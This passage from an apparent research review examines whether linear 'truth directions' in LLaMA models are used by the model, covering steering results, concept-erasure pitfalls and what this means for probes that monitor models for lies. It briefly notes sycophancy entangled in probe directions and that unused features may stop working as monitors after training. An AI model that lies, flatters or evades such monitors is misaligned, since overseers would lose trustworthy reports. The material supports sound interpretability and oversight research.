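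Let $PD$ be the average of $P(\text{TRUE}) - P(\text{FALSE})$ in the model's answers. $PD^+$ is its value for true statements, $PD^-$ its value for false ones, and an asterisk marks the values after the intervention. The normalised indirect effects (NIEs) are

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} = \frac{PD^-_* - PD^-}{PD^+ - PD^-}, \qquad \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = \frac{PD^+_* - PD^+}{PD^- - PD^+}.$$

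For example, suppose that $PD^+ = 0.8$ and $PD^- = -0.6$, and that adding the direction raises the value for false statements to 0.45. The NIE is $(0.45 + 0.6)/(0.8 + 0.6) = 0.75$, so the intervention moves the model's answers for false statements three quarters of the way to its answers for true ones.

These are the results for LLaMA-2:

| Training data | Method | 13B, false→true | 13B, true→false | 70B, false→true | 70B, true→false |
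|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| | Difference in means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negated cities | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| | Difference in means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" | Logistic regression | .28 | .27 | .61 | .96 |
| | Difference in means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Logistic regression | .07 | .13 | .54 | 1.02 |
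| | Difference in means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| | Difference in means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

Probe directions computed from sentences about cities strongly affected the model's judgement of translations, so the model must use something that the two kinds of statement share. In the 13B model, difference-in-means directions had much larger effects than logistic regression directions, although both kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well.

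The scaling favours the difference in means, though. Let $\delta$ be the vector from the average false statement to the average true one, and let $\varphi$ be the angle between $\delta$ and the probe's weights. The scaled step has length $|\delta|\cos\varphi$ and moves the activation a distance of $|\delta|\cos^2\varphi$ along $\delta$. For a difference-in-means probe, $\varphi$ is zero, so the step is the whole of $\delta$. If a logistic regression probe is at 60 degrees to $\delta$, its step is half as long and moves the activation only a quarter of the way along $\delta$. The low scores show that the 13B model doesn't read truth along the logistic regression direction alone, because the scaled step would then have been enough, but they don't show which method would have more effect at the same step length.

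### Why did the direction from likely text work?

The likelihood probes described earlier classified true and false statements poorly overall, yet the bottom rows of the table show that their difference-in-means direction moved the 13B model's answers by .70 and .54, and the 70B model's by .68 and .27. So the small and inconsistent effect mentioned in the section on likely text doesn't hold for this method in these models. Marks and Tegmark describe the likelihood direction as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth probes. But in the 13B model, it had a larger effect both ways than the direction from the "larger than" and "smaller than" datasets combined.

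The sum of the two NIEs helps to show how serious this is. From the definitions,

$$\text{NIE}_{\text{false}\to\text{true}} + \text{NIE}_{\text{true}\to\text{false}} = 1 + \frac{PD^-_* - PD^+_*}{PD^+ - PD^-}.$$

The sum is above 1 only if the altered false statements end up with a higher average than the altered true ones. If an intervention only stopped the model from telling the statements apart, the sum would be exactly 1, even if the intervention also shifted all the answers towards TRUE or FALSE. For the likelihood direction, the sum is 1.24 in the 13B model and 0.95 in the 70B model. For the direction from cities and negated cities, it is 1.82 in the 13B model and 1.76 in the 70B model. So in the 13B model, the likelihood direction reversed the order of the averages, with a gap about a quarter the size of the original. In the 70B model, we can't distinguish its effect from a failure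 to tell the statements apart combined with a shift towards TRUE.

Another result from the 13B model supports the same conclusion. Adding "smaller than" sentences to the training data made the probe more accurate on translations but reduced its effects from .71 and .79 to .26 and .53. Pooling the two kinds of sentence cancels features whose correlation with truth changes sign between them, but keeps a general truth feature (see the section on fitting). If effects roughly add up, the cancelled features produced much of the "larger than" direction's effect on translations.

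Marks and Tegmark suggest that the likelihood direction worked because truth and text probability have a correlation of .95 on the Spanish translations. This is plausible, and it means an effect on that dataset can't show which of the two properties the model was using. The effect can't distinguish truth from common belief either, since people who know Spanish believe the true translations.

Repeating the experiment on negated translations, where the correlation is −.89, would be more informative. Adding a truth direction should still push the answer towards TRUE. If the direction makes the model treat the two words as a match, adding it should push the answer towards FALSE, because the "not" reverses what a match implies. A direction that only makes the word "TRUE" more likely would also pass this test, so the experimenter would have to vary the answer words too, for instance by asking whether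 the statement is wrong. Harding also recommends comparing the effect with that of random interventions that move the activation equally far.

### General directions and specific ones

Ying and colleagues ran a different test of use on Llama-3.1-8B. As described in the section on transfer, they had separated a general truth direction from directions that work in only one domain. They now added each direction at layer 15 while the model considered 1,024 factual questions. For every question they compared the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the change in

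$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{wrong}).$$

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects are tiny, multiplying the odds of the correct answer over the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93. The changes were about +0.10 and −0.11 on the questions where the model was already most confident of the right answer, and almost zero where it had favoured the wrong one. The directions that raised the difference did so by making the wrong answer less likely, without changing the probability of the right one.

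There is some reason to expect a larger effect from a truth feature that the model uses. In Ravfogel and colleagues' test on LLaMA-3-8B, described earlier, false sentences in the context made a correct answer about 4.5 times less likely, a drop of about 1.5 in its log probability. The steering effects are only about a twentieth of that size, though the two measures aren't quite the same.

Ying and colleagues offer two explanations for the general direction's negative effect. The direction may mix factual truth with sycophancy, which is irrelevant to these questions, and the sycophancy-specific direction did even more harm. Or the general direction may be a sum of domain-specific directions that affect the output only separately. The second explanation is weak by itself, because if most of the parts help a little, adding their sum should usually help too, unless a harmful part outweighs the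 rest.

If use by the model is required, none of the directions tested here meets all of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. The general direction is accurate and uniform, but the experiment found no sign that the model uses it as a marker of truth. The domain-specific directions have some of the expected effect but aren't uniform. The experiment covers only one small model, one layer and one kind of question, so it is weak evidence that larger models don't use a general truth feature. Harding also notes that later layers may contain back-up mechanisms that cancel the effect of an intervention, which could produce a null result even if the model uses the feature.

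### Erasing a concept can remove its neighbours

Another way to test whether the model uses a concept is to remove the concept from the activations and see whether the model gets worse at its task. Researchers usually do this with the repeated projection described in the section on transfer, continuing until no linear probe can find the concept. If performance falls, they conclude that the model was using the concept.

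Kumar and colleagues proved that this conclusion can be wrong. As explained in the section on fitting, a probe can give weight to a correlated feature even when the concept's own features are sufficient. Removing the probe's direction then removes part of the correlated feature, leaves part of the concept behind, and mixes what remains of the two. In their example, a classifier predicts people's professions from a profession feature alone, but the probe for gender also gives that feature some weight. Projecting out the probe's direction can make the classifier, which had ignored gender, give two people in the same profession different predictions because of their gender. The resulting drop in accuracy looks like evidence that the original classifier relied on gender.

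The same thing could happen with truth and common belief. Suppose that the activations encode truth $T$ and belief $F$ along two perpendicular directions with equal strength, each taking the value 1 or −1. The model answers questions using only belief. A researcher fits a truth probe whose weights are 0.8 on truth and 0.6 on belief, and removes its direction. The belief coordinate changes from $F$ to

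$$F - 0.6\,(0.8T + 0.6F) = 0.64F - 0.48T.$$

On statements where truth and belief agree, the signal the model uses shrinks from 1 to 0.16. With noise of standard deviation 0.2 in each direction, the model's accuracy on those statements falls from almost 100% to 84%. The researcher would conclude that the model was using truth, when it was using only belief.

On statements where truth and belief disagree, the signal grows from 1 to 1.12, so the model would follow belief even more reliably. Testing these statements separately would show that erasing "truth" hadn't made the model less likely to repeat popular mistakes.

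Kumar and colleagues also found this effect in experiments on a synthetic task and on datasets for natural language inference, sentiment analysis and detecting mentions in tweets. Repeated projection removed more of the features needed for the main task when those features were more strongly correlated with the concept. Eventually the classifier was guessing at random. When they started with a classifier that didn't use the concept at all, the procedure either made it use the concept or lowered its accuracy.

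This also makes the steering results harder to interpret. Ying and colleagues obtained their general and specific directions by repeated projection, so removing each general direction may also have removed parts of other features. They acknowledge the method isn't ideal for erasing a concept and say they chose it because it yields many accurate directions at right angles to one another.

### Does a truth direction have to be used?

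Researchers disagree about whether a model must use a direction for it to count as a truth direction. Ying and colleagues define truth directions by encoding alone, so a direction qualifies if it separates true from false statements, even if it has no effect on the output. Harding requires use, as do Herrmann and Levinstein. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) gives a reason for requiring more than encoding: tree rings carry information about a tree's age even if no system treats them as being about age.

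Baker and colleagues argue that neither approach is more correct, because they suit different kinds of research. Defining representations by information alone lets researchers study what a network encodes without first settling how it works, but this definition can't identify errors. For example, when someone wears glasses that flip the image, their visual system carries as much information as before, but they reach to the wrong side, and it is natural to say that their visual system misrepresents where things are. The same problem arises when a probe has an AUROC of 0 on negated sentences. The probe separates true sentences from false ones perfectly but ranks them in reverse, and the activations alone don't determine which end of the direction means "true".

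A direction could separate true from false statements in every domain but barely affect what the model writes. If a truth direction only has to encode truth, this is a general truth direction, and its weak effect is a further fact about the model. Ying and colleagues suggest that such a direction may suffice for monitoring but not for changing behaviour. If the model also has to use the direction, it shows that the model carries information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. The probe's scores would then be like the forecasts based on the uncle's advice, which are accurate but aren't his opinions.

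Which view is more helpful depends on what the probe is for. Fact-checking only requires accurate scores, so a direction the model ignores would do, provided it still worked on conflicting cases. But someone trying to catch lies needs to know what the model itself treats as true, and information the model never uses can't show that.

A direction the model does not use may also be less reliable as a monitor over time. If a model relies on a feature, scrambling that feature would make the model's output worse, so further training puts some pressure on the model to preserve it. There is no such pressure to preserve a feature that has no effect on the output, so a developer who monitors one has more reason to retest the probe after each round of training.
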